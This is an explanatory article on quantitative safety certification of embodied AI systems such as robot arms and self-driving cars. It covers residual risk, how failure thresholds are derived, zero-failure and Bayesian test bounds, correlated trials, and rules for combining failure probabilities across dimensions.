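# Quantitative certification of embodied AI systems for deployment

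## What does it mean to certify an embodied AI system as fit to deploy?

An embodied AI system, such as a warehouse robot arm, a humanoid or a self-driving car, combines a learned model with the physical machine through which it senses and acts. Certifying such a system as fit to deploy means establishing, on evidence that an assessor has examined, that the risk of harm is low enough for a stated use. Quantitative certification requires an estimate of how often the system fails and a limit on how often it is allowed to fail.

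Aviation authorities have worked with limits of this kind since the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The estimate is harder to make for learned systems, and He, Fan and colleagues (2025) give two reasons in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*. First, the number of situations to consider grows exponentially with the number of ways a street or a kitchen can vary. Second, dangerous situations are so rare that most of the data a developer collects contain little information about them.

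### The system, its conditions of use and its failures

The learned part of the system is a policy, a neural network that takes in sensor readings and outputs the next movement. Many recent policies for robot arms are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a plain-language instruction ("put the cup on the tray") into motor commands. Developers train such a model on broad data, then fine-tune it for particular tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a review of robot capabilities in 2026, every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks uses a pretrained model, and robots do not yet perform those tasks reliably enough for widespread commercial deployment. Nobody wrote the policy's behaviour down as rules, so an assessor has no specification of it to check line by line.

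The assessor judges the policy together with the hardware it controls and, just as importantly, the conditions of use. The same network driving an arm with weaker brakes, or with a camera ten centimetres lower, is a different system with a different chance of hurting someone. Engineers record the conditions of use in an operational design domain (ODD), which lists the places, tasks, people, weather and loads for which the maker intends the system. For example, an ODD might cover a dry warehouse floor with trained staff and boxes under 15 kilograms, but not the same warehouse on a day when a school class visits.

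A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a moving arm, a heavy load or a hot drink. A failure mode is one way the system can go wrong, such as picking the wrong object, losing its grip, or continuing to move after touching a person. A single hazard can cause harm through many failure modes, and many failure modes harm no one.

Engineers count failures per demand or per hour, and confusing the two can make a comparison wrong by orders of magnitude. A failure probability per demand is the chance that the system fails on one task, or that a safety device fails on one occasion when it is needed. A failure rate is the expected number of failures per hour of operation. Multiplying the probability per demand by the number of demands per hour gives the failure rate. An arm that fails on one item in 10,000 and handles 600 items an hour has a failure rate of 0.06 per hour, or one failure about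 every 17 hours. Per-demand figures suit functions that are idle until needed, such as an emergency stop, while hourly figures suit functions that work continuously, such as keeping a humanoid upright.

### Benchmark scores, safety claims and certificates

A benchmark success rate is the share of trials that a policy completes on a fixed set of tasks, and it depends heavily on the set. On RLBench, a benchmark in controlled simulation, the best method in early 2026 had a success rate of 89.4%, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, a news report on Stanford's AI Index. The same report gives 12.4% for the best team on BEHAVIOR-1K, which covers 1,000 realistic household activities. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) describes systematic real-world evaluations as scarce,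 and reports tests of four models on four tasks, both in simulation and on a real robot.

Even a very high score on real hardware leaves out much of what a safety assessor wants to know. The robot arm in *Visual Sensor Fusion Based Autonomous Robotic System for Assistive Drinking* (2021) brings a cup to the user's mouth. It succeeded in 430 of 432 deliveries, a rate of 99.54%. In one failure, the camera system lost track of the user, and the arm stopped and returned to its starting position. In the other, the user had tilted their head back slightly, the cup met the chin, and the arm kept going and pushed the person backwards. The success rate counts both failures equally, but an assessor concerned with injury would count one hazardous failure in 432 deliveries. The assessor would then want to know how often users tilt their heads, and whether any of the 430 successes involved too much force.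 *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey by SparkLab and several university groups, makes the general point that a completion rate does not distinguish safe success from success through unsafe behaviour.

A safety claim has a narrower scope than a benchmark. The survey ties each claim to a particular system configuration, physical body, range of tasks, environment, authority structure and body of evidence. If any of these changes, someone has to show that the claim still holds. Ando (2026), in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, similarly distinguishes capability evidence from deployment evidence and argues for evaluating the "model-in-system", meaning the policy together with its body, site, human workflow, safety infrastructure and governance. Ando would also extend the ODD into a "dynamic site envelope", because sites and models change after installation.

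A certificate is a formal statement by an assessor that such a claim meets a named standard or threshold. The assessor has checked the evidence and answers for the result, but the certificate adds no new fact about the robot. Machine-learning researchers also use the word for a computed bound. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) work with a statistical tool that randomly perturbs a network's inputs, within a set size, and estimates the probability of a wrong output. They propose that regulators accept the resulting bound as a compliance certificate before deployment, and their case study is an autonomous braking system. The bound is useful evidence about a perception network, but it covers only the perturbations the analyst chose to sample, which do not include worn brakes, a wet road or a misheard instruction.

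### Residual risk as an expected value

Residual risk is the risk of harm that remains after all safety measures are in place. He and colleagues define it as an average over everything the system will meet in use:

$$R = E_{P(x;\phi,\pi)}[f(x)]$$

Here $x$ is a scenario, a sequence of events such as one delivery or one drive across town. The system's dynamics $\phi$ and its environment's dynamics $\pi$ together produce the distribution of scenarios $P(x;\phi,\pi)$. The failure indicator $f(x)$ is 1 if the scenario is unsafe and 0 if it is safe, so $R$ is the probability that a scenario drawn at random from actual use is unsafe. He and colleagues call $R$ a failure rate, but strictly it is a probability per scenario, which must be multiplied by the number of scenarios in an hour to give a rate per hour. If $f$ instead measures severity, so that a crushed hand counts more than a bruise, the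 same formula gives expected harm.

Suppose a mobile robot fails only when a person steps into its path, and then in 1 of every 100 such cases. In a warehouse where people do this in one task out of 1,000, the residual risk is $1/1{,}000 \times 1/100 = 10^{-5}$ per task. In a hospital corridor where they do it in one task out of 20, the same robot and software have a residual risk of $5 \times 10^{-4}$ per task, fifty times as much. A failure probability without a stated ODD therefore means little. People complicate the calculation further by reacting to the robot. He and colleagues suggest assuming reasonable worst cases for anything that responds to the system, including people who try to defeat its safeguards, and using observed frequencies for things that do not, such as weather.

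The certification claim is that $R < \theta$, where $\theta$ is the largest acceptable residual risk. The number of trials needed to support this claim is a statistical question, but the choice of $\theta$ is not.

### Where thresholds come from

A regulator can measure how often a robot injures people, but measurement can't determine how many injuries are acceptable in return for its work. Levy and Perl therefore split certification into two stages. First, in what they call a "normative act", a competent authority sets an acceptable failure probability and the domain of inputs to which it applies. Engineers then test whether the system's failure probability stays below that limit. They say no major regulatory framework for AI, including the EU AI Act, defines acceptable risk as a number.

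He and colleagues give figures for large-scale deployment of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour for aircraft, $10^{-4}$ per item for manipulation robots, and a crash rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$ "per population" for self-driving cars. These figures have different units and very different origins.

The aircraft figure of $10^{-9}$ per hour has the clearest history. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current US Federal Aviation Administration guidance for airliners, traces it to the British authority that certified Concorde. That authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems, so it wanted system-caused severe accidents kept below one in 10 million hours, or $10^{-7}$ per hour. Checking the total required analysing every hazard on the aircraft together, which proved impractical. The authority therefore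 assumed that no more than 100 system failure conditions could be catastrophic and gave each an equal share of the limit, $10^{-7}/100 = 10^{-9}$. JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, an older text from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, gives the same derivation and notes that the number 100 is assumed "arbitrarily".

The $10^{-9}$ limit applies to each catastrophic failure condition, and the budget for all the aircraft's systems together is a hundred times larger. He and colleagues omit this distinction. They also attribute the figure to a European specification for smaller aeroplanes, although it was derived for airliners. The FAA says its values are not goals or expectations for accident rates. If a single failure would destroy the aircraft, a manufacturer normally cannot justify the design by calculating that the failure is rare.

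He and colleagues cite a 2025 *Science Robotics* article by Howe and Liu on the reliability of manipulation as the source of the robot figure. The figure is a failure rate per demand, where a demand is one item handled. For the arm that handles 600 items an hour, $10^{-4}$ per item is 0.06 failures per hour, or 60 million times the aviation number. The ratio is almost no guide to whether robots are more dangerous than aircraft, because a dropped parcel is usually a nuisance, whereas a catastrophic failure condition normally means the loss of the aeroplane. A limit of $10^{-4}$ per item may be demanding for handling errors, but applied to injuries it would allow about one every two shifts.

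The figure for cars comes from a survey. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) presented 499 people with traffic risks of varying frequency and recorded how many accepted each. Insurance Journal (2018) describes the respondents as a convenience sample of residents of Tianjin, half of whom judged human-driven vehicles and half self-driving ones. He and colleagues take $5 \times 10^{-7}$ as the level that half of the respondents would accept. They call it a crash rate, but the survey expressed risk as one fatality per given number of people or vehicle-kilometres. Most crashes kill nobody, so a limit on crashes at that level is much stricter than the limit the respondents judged. Risk per person also depends on fleet size, because doubling the number of equally safe cars doubles the risk. No manufacturer could verify such a figure for a single vehicle,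 and the opinion of half a convenience sample in one city is weak support for using it elsewhere.

### Proof for every scenario, testing, and proof of a bound

The most ambitious way to show that a system meets a threshold is to prove that $f(x) = 0$ for every scenario in the operating environment, which makes the threshold unnecessary. He and colleagues call this provable deterministic safety. Engineers have had some success with it for systems in simple environments. For a household robot with a large multimodal model, the computation becomes intractable, and simplifying it enough to be feasible means treating many safe situations as unsafe. He and colleagues know of no self-driving car that anyone has shown to be free of crashes in real traffic.

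Plain testing, or empirical evaluation, draws $n$ scenarios, usually in a simulator, and takes the fraction that turn out unsafe:

$$R \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i), \qquad x_i \sim P(x;\hat\phi,\hat\pi)$$

The weak point of the estimate is its reliance on $\hat\phi$ and $\hat\pi$, the simulated robot and the simulated world. If people in the simulator never stumble, the estimate may be too low no matter how many runs the tester adds. Testing in the real world removes this discrepancy, but the time, money and danger involved limit its scale.

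He and colleagues argue for a third approach, provable probabilistic safety, which means proving $R < \theta$. The system may fail in some scenarios, provided that these are rare enough in total. They would use formal proof for the scenarios that allow it and statistics for the rest. Outside the proven region, they show that the claim holds if the measured failure fraction plus three error terms is below $\theta$. The errors are the sampling error from a finite number of tests, the gap between the simulated and the real system, and the gap between the simulated and the real environment. Suppose simulation gives a failure fraction of $10^{-4}$ and the analyst can bound each error at $2 \times 10^{-4}$. The sum is $7 \times 10^{-4}$, which is below a threshold of $10^{-3}$ but above one of $5 \times 10^{-4}$. More simulated runs would not be enough to meet the lower threshold, because they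 shrink only the sampling error, and the other terms already add up to $5 \times 10^{-4}$.

He and colleagues rate this approach as reliable as deterministic proof and almost as feasible as testing in simulation, which seems generous. To bound the two simulation gaps, an analyst has to know something about the real distribution of scenarios, including dangerous ones, for which data are scarce. He and colleagues describe both calculations as hard and unfinished. Until someone can do them, the proof is only as good as the bounds the analyst assumes. The inequality is still a better form for a certification claim than a bare test result, because each assumption has its own term and an assessor can dispute it.

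### Two routes, and the assumption they share

Engineers seldom estimate $R$ as a whole. One way to divide it is into dimensions, which are classes of failure that they assess separately, such as misreading an instruction, operating outside the ODD, or colliding with someone. They estimate a failure probability for each dimension, combine the results into one figure for the whole system, and compare that figure with $\theta$. Each dimension can then have its own tests and specialists, but any rule for combining the probabilities depends on an assumption about how the failures are related.

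The integrity-level route starts from the safety functions, which are meant to keep risk acceptable when something else goes wrong, such as a protective stop that cuts motor power when a person enters the robot's work area. Assessors give each function an integrity level, a grade that corresponds to a tolerable failure rate or a risk class and determines how rigorously the maker must build and check the function. The grade covers rigour as well as failure rates largely because of software. Worn parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, but a software fault is systematic, meaning that every copy contains it and it causes a failure whenever its trigger recurs. The JAA therefore excludes software from direct use of the probability methods in its guidance, reasoning that nobody can feasibly assess the number or kind of errors that remain after development and testing. It refers manufacturers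 to separate documents for controlling software.

Both routes lean on independence. Two failures are independent if the occurrence of one does not change the probability of the other, in which case the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. Take a delivery robot with a camera-based person detector and a laser scanner, each of which fails on one task in 1,000. If the robot needs both devices to complete a delivery, they form a series combination: the delivery fails if either device fails. Assuming independence, the probability is

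$$1 - (1 - 0.001)(1 - 0.001) = 0.001999.$$

Now consider collisions. If either device on its own can stop the robot in time, the pair forms a redundant combination, and the protection fails only when both fail on the same task:

$$0.001 \times 0.001 = 10^{-6}.$$

That one-in-a-million figure is correct only if the camera and scanner fail independently. Suppose that steam from a kitchen is a common cause that blinds both devices together and accounts for all their failures. The probability of losing both is then 0.001, which is 1,000 times the calculated figure. The FAA defines redundancy as more than one *independent* way of performing a function, and it counts any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent as a single failure. Under that rule, the maker of the delivery robot could not claim $10^{-6}$ until it had shown that the camera and scanner do not fail for a shared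 reason.

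## How much testing supports a failure probability?

In the delivery robot example, the laser scanner failed on one task in 1,000, and the maker would have to get a figure like that from testing. Suppose the maker watches for a single failure mode, the scanner missing a person in the robot's path, and runs $n$ tasks without seeing it. If the true failure probability per task is $p$ and the tasks are independent, the probability of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability drops to 5%:

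$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$. To support a claim of at most one failure in 1,000 tasks, the maker needs about 3,000 tasks without a failure for 95% confidence, or about 4,600 for 99%. The 95% means that a scanner with a failure rate above the claimed bound would pass the 3,000-task test at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that the scanner meets the bound.

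The same reasoning works for failure rates. At a constant rate of $\lambda$ failures per hour, the chance of $T$ hours without a failure is $e^{-\lambda T}$, so the upper bound on the rate is $3/T$. Showing that a rate is below $10^{-6}$ per hour takes about 3 million failure-free hours. A hundred robots running day and night accumulate 876,000 hours a year, so they would need 3.4 years.

### When some trials fail

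The Clopper-Pearson bound extends the calculation to a test with $k$ failures. It is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a probability of 5%:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05$$

For small $p$ the solution is again a constant divided by $n$, and the constant grows with the number of failures.

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Hours needed to support $10^{-6}$ per hour | Time for 100 robots |
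|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3.0 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4.7 million | 5.4 years |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6.3 million | 7.2 years |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10.5 million | 12.0 years |
| 10 | 17.0/n | 17.0 million | 19.4 years |

The maker has to fix the length of the test in advance. A maker who keeps testing until the bound drops below the target gets several chances to pass, so the real confidence falls below 95%.

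The assistive drinking arm described earlier had one hazardous failure in 432 deliveries, an observed rate of 0.23%. The upper bound on the failure rate is 1.1%, or one delivery in 91. A user who drinks ten times a day would be pushed once every six weeks at the observed rate, but once every nine days at the upper bound.

Most robot research works with far smaller samples. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number of real trials at 20 to 40. A policy that succeeds in all of 30 trials could still fail almost one time in ten. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a paper on generating robot policies automatically, gives a 95% interval of 72% to 100% for the success rate after ten successes in ten trials. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower limit of 83.2% for 20 successes in 20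 trials.

Samples of this size are mostly used to compare policies, and even that takes more trials than is customary. Gao and colleagues calculate that telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 trials per policy. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, recommends about 100 real trials to measure one success rate to within ten percentage points. It also reports that a sequential test, which scores partial progress and stops once the evidence is sufficient, cuts real trials by about 45%. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops sequential tests for such graded scores. These tests are a good way to find the better policy, but they can't put a limit on how often an arm hits someone, because they measure only how far it usually gets through a task.

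### A bound is not an average

Some researchers report a Bayesian posterior instead of a bound. They start with a prior distribution over the unknown probability and update it with the test results. *Memory Without Curation* (2026), a paper on memory in robot policies, uses a uniform prior, under which every success rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before testing. After $s$ successes in $n$ trials, the posterior is a Beta$(s+1,\, n-s+1)$ distribution.

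For 1,000 trials without a failure, the posterior mean of the failure probability is 1/1002, or about 0.001. The zero-failure bound from the same trials is 0.003, which is also the 95% point of the posterior. The mean is the right number for predicting whether the next trial will fail, but it is a weak safety limit because the posterior leaves a 37% chance that the true probability is higher. The mean also depends heavily on the prior when there are no failures. The Jeffreys prior, another common default, cuts it to about 0.0005. A certificate that gives a posterior mean where a reader expects an upper bound understates the bound by a factor of three or more.

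### Trials that resemble one another

These figures all assume that the trials are a random sample of real use within the ODD, that they are independent, and that the system stays the same throughout. Retraining the network creates a new system, so test hours from before the retraining don't count toward it.

Independence is hard to achieve with robots. Testers tend to use one room, one set of objects and one operator, and whatever makes the first trial easy also makes the next one easy. Statisticians measure this resemblance with the intra-cluster correlation $\rho$, which is 0 if outcomes in the same room are no more alike than outcomes in different rooms, and 1 if they are always identical. When $n$ trials fall into groups of $m$, the effective sample size is

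$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If 1,000 trials are split into 50 in each of 20 rooms, with $\rho = 0.1$, they are equivalent to about 170 independent trials, and the zero-failure bound rises from 0.3% to about 1.8%. If all 1,000 take place in one room, they are equivalent to about ten. More trials in that room would hardly help, because the effective sample size from one room can never exceed $1/\rho$. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the single-group version of the formula for people's ratings of AI outputs and likewise finds that no number of further observations can overcome this limit.

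The formula describes the variance of an average, so it is only a rough guide to a zero-failure bound. The tester also cannot estimate $\rho$ from a test without failures, because every outcome is the same. The tester has to take $\rho$ from other data or use many rooms with few trials in each.

Long tests create another kind of dependence. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated benchmark of industrial robot tasks, each job starts from whatever state the previous ones left. The paper concludes that an analyst must either treat the whole run as the statistical unit or model the dependence among its jobs. It adds that the standard corrections can be unreliable with few runs.

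Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how badly dependence can mislead. They add one number to the usual model, the probability $q$ that a failure is followed directly by another failure. The chance of passing $n$ tests is then

$$(1-p)\left(1 - \frac{(1-q)\,p}{1-p}\right)^{n-1}$$

which reduces to $(1-p)^n$ when $q = p$. Consider a system that fails on one demand in 1,000. If its failures are independent, it passes 3,000 tests with a probability of 5%. If nine failures in ten lead straight to another, it passes with a probability of 74%, because the failures bunch into rare streaks and most tests fall between them. In the extreme case of $q = 1$, the length of the test makes no difference at all. Salako and Zhao point out that a system with a failure probability worse than $10^{-4}$ could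 then pass any number of tests with a probability of up to 0.9999.

### Starting from prior knowledge

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing and can use that knowledge to shorten the test. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior distribution over probabilities as small as $10^{-8}$. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of prior belief, such as 90% confidence that the system meets its design goal. The assessor then uses the prior that fits this statement and gives the least confidence in the claim about failure probability.

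If the assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the failure probability is at most $\varepsilon$, and wants to claim that it is at most a larger value $b$, the worst prior has a simple form. It places probability $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $b$, where an unacceptable system is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After $n$ trials without a failure, the confidence in the claim is

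$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to deaths per mile. Human drivers in the United States had a fatality rate of $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$ per mile in 2013. By the classical bound, a self-driving car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. With the method, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs only 69 million. One who starts out 10% confident of this needs 476 million, which is more than the classical bound requires.

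The saving is justified only if the prior is, and 90% confidence in a rate of about $10^{-10}$ is a strong assumption to make before testing for a rate of $10^{-8}$. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. They call the problem of justifying strong enough priors for self-driving cars unsolved. The method also cannot support any claim stricter than $\varepsilon$, however long the test. A single death greatly increases the mileage needed. To claim $4.12 \times 10^{-9}$ after one fatality, the assessor with the strong prior needs 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for an assessor with a uniform prior.

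The method looks more practical for modest targets. With 90% prior confidence in a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ per mile, about 830 failure-free miles could support a claim of $10^{-3}$ per mile for an inspection vehicle on an offshore rig. The classical bound requires 3,000 miles.

Salako and Zhao use the same approach for an assessor who doubts that the tests are independent. In their example, a nuclear protection system has a target of $10^{-4}$ failures per demand, and the assessor gives a 5% probability that the tests are positively correlated. Confidence first rises as clean tests accumulate, then peaks and falls towards zero. It falls because, as the clean record grows, strong correlation explains it increasingly better than independent testing of a slightly imperfect system does. The tests may have been too easy, for example, or the checker may have missed failures. The best response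 is to rule out such explanations directly, for example by having someone other than the person who wrote the success criteria score the runs, as *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes. The decline also comes partly from the prior. In preliminary results, Salako and Zhao found much better agreement with the ordinary calculation when the assessor allowed some chance that the software had no faults.

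### Testing where failures are likely

Importance sampling concentrates tests on dangerous cases, then corrects for this. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) presents a version developed at the University of California, Berkeley, with DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment.

Dietrich and colleagues begin with a set of starting conditions that a simplified model classes as safe. They fit a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, to simulated runs to estimate the boundary between safe and unsafe starts, and choose new runs close to it. They then draw a share $\alpha$ of the test cases from the suspected failure region and the rest from normal operation. Each failure is weighted by its probability in normal operation divided by its probability in the test, so a failure from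 a start that is ten times as likely in the test as in normal operation counts as a tenth of a failure. Because a share $1-\alpha$ of the cases comes from normal operation, no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. This limit lets them prove an upper bound on the true failure probability.

The method was tested on two simulated systems. In the first, a car had to brake behind another, and the simplified model assumed much harder braking than the car could manage. The true failure probability was 0.00845. The gap between the new bound and this value shrank roughly as $1/N$ for $N$ runs, while the gap for the ordinary binomial bound shrank at about $1/\sqrt{N}$. The second system was a drone holding its height, with a failure probability of about 0.0137. After a million runs, the new bound was 0.0138 and the binomial bound was 0.0143, so a much more complicated method gave only a small improvement.

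Failure probabilities near 1% are also far above the rates that usually matter in certification. The bound contains a term that stays above $8.6/N$ at 95% confidence, however well the tester chooses the cases. Supporting a claim of $10^{-6}$ would take more than 8.6 million simulated runs, compared with 3 million for a plain test that finds no failures. The method helps when the true probability is close enough to the threshold that a plain test would keep finding failures and its bound would tighten slowly.

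DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* states that the simulator has to match the real system well enough and that the assumed distribution of normal operation has to be appropriate. The second condition matters more here than in ordinary testing because that distribution is used to calculate every weight.

### Combining simulated and real trials

Badithela and colleagues deal with the mismatch between simulator and reality by measuring it. Their method, SureSim, runs the same cases on a real robot and in simulation, and uses the average difference to correct a much larger set of simulations:

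$$\text{estimate} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{sim}_i}_{\text{many simulations}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (\text{real}_j - \text{sim}_j)}_{\text{few matched pairs}}$$

This is the simplest form. The variant that performed best also includes the simulated scores from the pairs in the first average. They tested it on a robot arm picking up about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and scored each attempt from 0 to 1. For a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate, real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 pairs and 700 extra simulations, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16, which reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For a general-purpose policy with a correlation of 0.59, the reduction was over 20%. When they dropped the one starting position that was hard in both settings, the correlation fell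 to about −0.05 and the reduction disappeared. Simulation helps only if the differences between paired scores vary less than the real scores do.

An interval 0.16 wide is narrow enough for judging general competence but too wide for certifying a rare hazard. When failures are rare, the robot and the simulator would agree in nearly every pair because neither failed. Sixty agreements are still consistent with disagreement in one case out of 20, and extra simulations don't reduce that uncertainty.

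### Estimates for the network alone

Other methods test only the learned network, which can process millions of inputs without moving a robot. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues) estimates how often a classifier will be wrong in use. It divides the possible inputs into cells small enough for each to have a single correct label. For each cell $i$, it estimates the probability $O_i$ that an input in real use falls there and the probability $\lambda_i$ that the network misclassifies such an input. The overall failure probability is $\sum_i O_i \lambda_i$. The $O_i$ make up the operational profile, which gives errors in common situations more weight than errors in rare ones.

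In a small example with two-dimensional inputs and 62,500 cells, the estimate was 0.00489, with a 97.5% upper bound of 0.00490. The same network got 1.8% of its test cases wrong, nearly four times the estimate. Dong and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the network is robust, but it is at least as plausible that the method misses some of the network's errors. Many cells contain no data, and for these the method takes the network's own majority answer as the correct label, so it counts consistent errors there as correct answers. The narrow margin between the estimate and the bound also depends on treating the cells' uncertainties as independent.

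The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels in a camera image. Dong and colleagues therefore compress small benchmark images to 8 or 16 features and evaluate only a sample of cells. This gives a useful estimate of a perception component's reliability, provided that the assessor accepts seven assumptions.

RoMA, the statistical tool that Levy and Perl propose for compliance certificates, needs fewer trials because it assumes the shape of a distribution. It creates many slightly altered copies of one input, such as an image of a pedestrian, and records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer for each copy. If these scores follow a normal distribution, their mean and standard deviation are enough to calculate how often a score would cross the threshold for an error, even if none did in the sample. gRoMA, an extended version, repeats this for randomly chosen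 inputs of one category, averages the results and adds an error margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to differ from the true average.

The calculation assumes that the scores are normally distributed, so RoMA first checks them with the Anderson-Darling test, a standard test for normality. If the scores fail, RoMA rescales them with a Box-Cox power transformation and tests again. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee is lost if the scores still fail, and they offer two alternatives. The developer can narrow the range of alterations until the scores look normal and mark everything outside it as uncertified, or count errors exhaustively, which requires computation that grows exponentially.

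Levy and Perl cite encouraging checks of RoMA. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, small enough for an exact count, its estimates were within 1% of the exact values and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. On language models with simulated typing errors, the scores often failed the normality test, but two estimates they quote were off by at most 0.17 percentage points.

That accuracy is ample for a failure probability of 5% but gives almost no information about one of $10^{-9}$, the threshold in their braking example. An event that rare lies six standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, whereas a sample of 1,000 scores seldom reaches much beyond three. Scores can therefore pass the normality test and still have a much fatter tail than a normal distribution at six. Levy and Perl also propose calculating the sample size for $10^{-9}$ at 99% confidence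 with Hoeffding's inequality, but do not give the result. It is about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ samples, half a billion times as many as the zero-failure bound requires, because the inequality does not account for failures being rare. The units also differ. The threshold is per operating hour, while RoMA gives a probability per altered input, and a camera taking 30 frames a second supplies 108,000 inputs an hour. The braking example is a proof of concept and includes no measurements.

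### Rates too low to test

At $10^{-9}$ failures per hour, the zero-failure bound requires 3 billion hours of testing, or about 3,400 years for the hundred robots. In 1993 Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, used this kind of arithmetic to argue that testing cannot establish the failure rates required of the most critical software. A larger budget would not solve the problem, because the maker will change the software after a serious failure, and the hours already logged will apply only to the old version. A simulator can supply hours faster, but then someone has to show that it reproduces one-in-a-billion events at the right frequency. Splitting the claim between redundant channels helps only if they fail independently. Zhao and colleagues, including Strigini, still regard it as well established that operation alone cannot make a convincing case for such rates, and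 that a convincing case would also need very strong prior beliefs, supported by other evidence.

Some software is small enough to test completely. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) estimates that a 32-core computer could try all $2^{27}$ (about 134 million) inputs to a function of three 8-bit integers and three on-off flags within 24 hours. Much embedded software is too large for this but small enough for millions of tests. Testing on this scale works well for the logic of a protective stop that compares a few sensor readings with fixed limits, but not for a policy that takes in camera images, since even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has more than a million bits.

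Many targets for robots are far less strict than $10^{-9}$. Showing that a robot meets the manipulation limit of $10^{-4}$ per item takes 30,000 items without a failure, or 50 hours for an arm handling 600 items an hour. If the arm drops one, the test grows to about 47,000 items and 79 hours. Direct testing is therefore practical for handling errors, provided that the items and conditions vary as they will in use. Injury rates are much harder to test. A fleet of 100,000 robots would take 3.4 years to log 3 billion hours, and people would have to work beside the robots for those years before the test was complete.

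## How are failure probabilities in several dimensions combined into one?

Testing gives the assessor an upper bound on the failure probability in each dimension, but the threshold $\theta$ applies to the whole system. For overall safety, the dimensions usually form a series combination. A robot is unsafe if it collides with people or brings a resident the wrong medicine, even if it does everything else correctly. The assessor therefore needs the probability that at least one dimension fails on a task. Redundant channels require a different calculation.

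Dimensions divide up the ways a task can go wrong, rather than the components of the system. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains that engineers can assess a power grid by drawing its generators, transformers and breakers, tracing the connections, and combining the known failure rates of the parts. A neural network doesn't divide into parts in this way, but an assessor can use dimensions without knowing what inside the network caused a failure. However, the combined figure covers only the dimensions that someone thought to list.

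### Four rules and the data they need

Let $f_i$ be the probability that dimension $i$ fails on a task. The product rule extends the calculation for the delivery robot's camera and scanner to $n$ dimensions that fail independently:

$$P(\text{any failure}) = 1 - (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\cdots(1-f_n)$$

It takes one number per dimension, plus a reason to believe in independence.

The union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, simply adds the probabilities:

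$$P(\text{any failure}) \le f_1 + f_2 + \cdots + f_n$$

Adding the failure probabilities for each dimension requires no assumption about how the failures are related. A task adds to the sum once for each dimension in which it fails, so the sum can be higher than the probability of failing in at least one dimension, but never lower.

Inclusion-exclusion corrects the double counting. With $F_i$ for the event that dimension $i$ fails, the formula for three dimensions is

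$$P(\text{any failure}) = \sum_i P(F_i) - \sum_{i<j} P(F_i \cap F_j) + P(F_1 \cap F_2 \cap F_3)$$

The result is exact, but the assessor has to know how often each dimension fails and how often every combination of them fails together, which is seven probabilities for three dimensions and 31 for five.

The chain rule works with successes. If $S_i$ is the event that dimension $i$ does not fail, then

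$$P(\text{no failure}) = P(S_1)\,P(S_2 \mid S_1)\,P(S_3 \mid S_1, S_2)\cdots$$

This is also exact and requires only one number per dimension. However, every number after the first is a success rate among tasks that succeeded in all the earlier dimensions, and a separate test of one dimension doesn't normally measure that rate.

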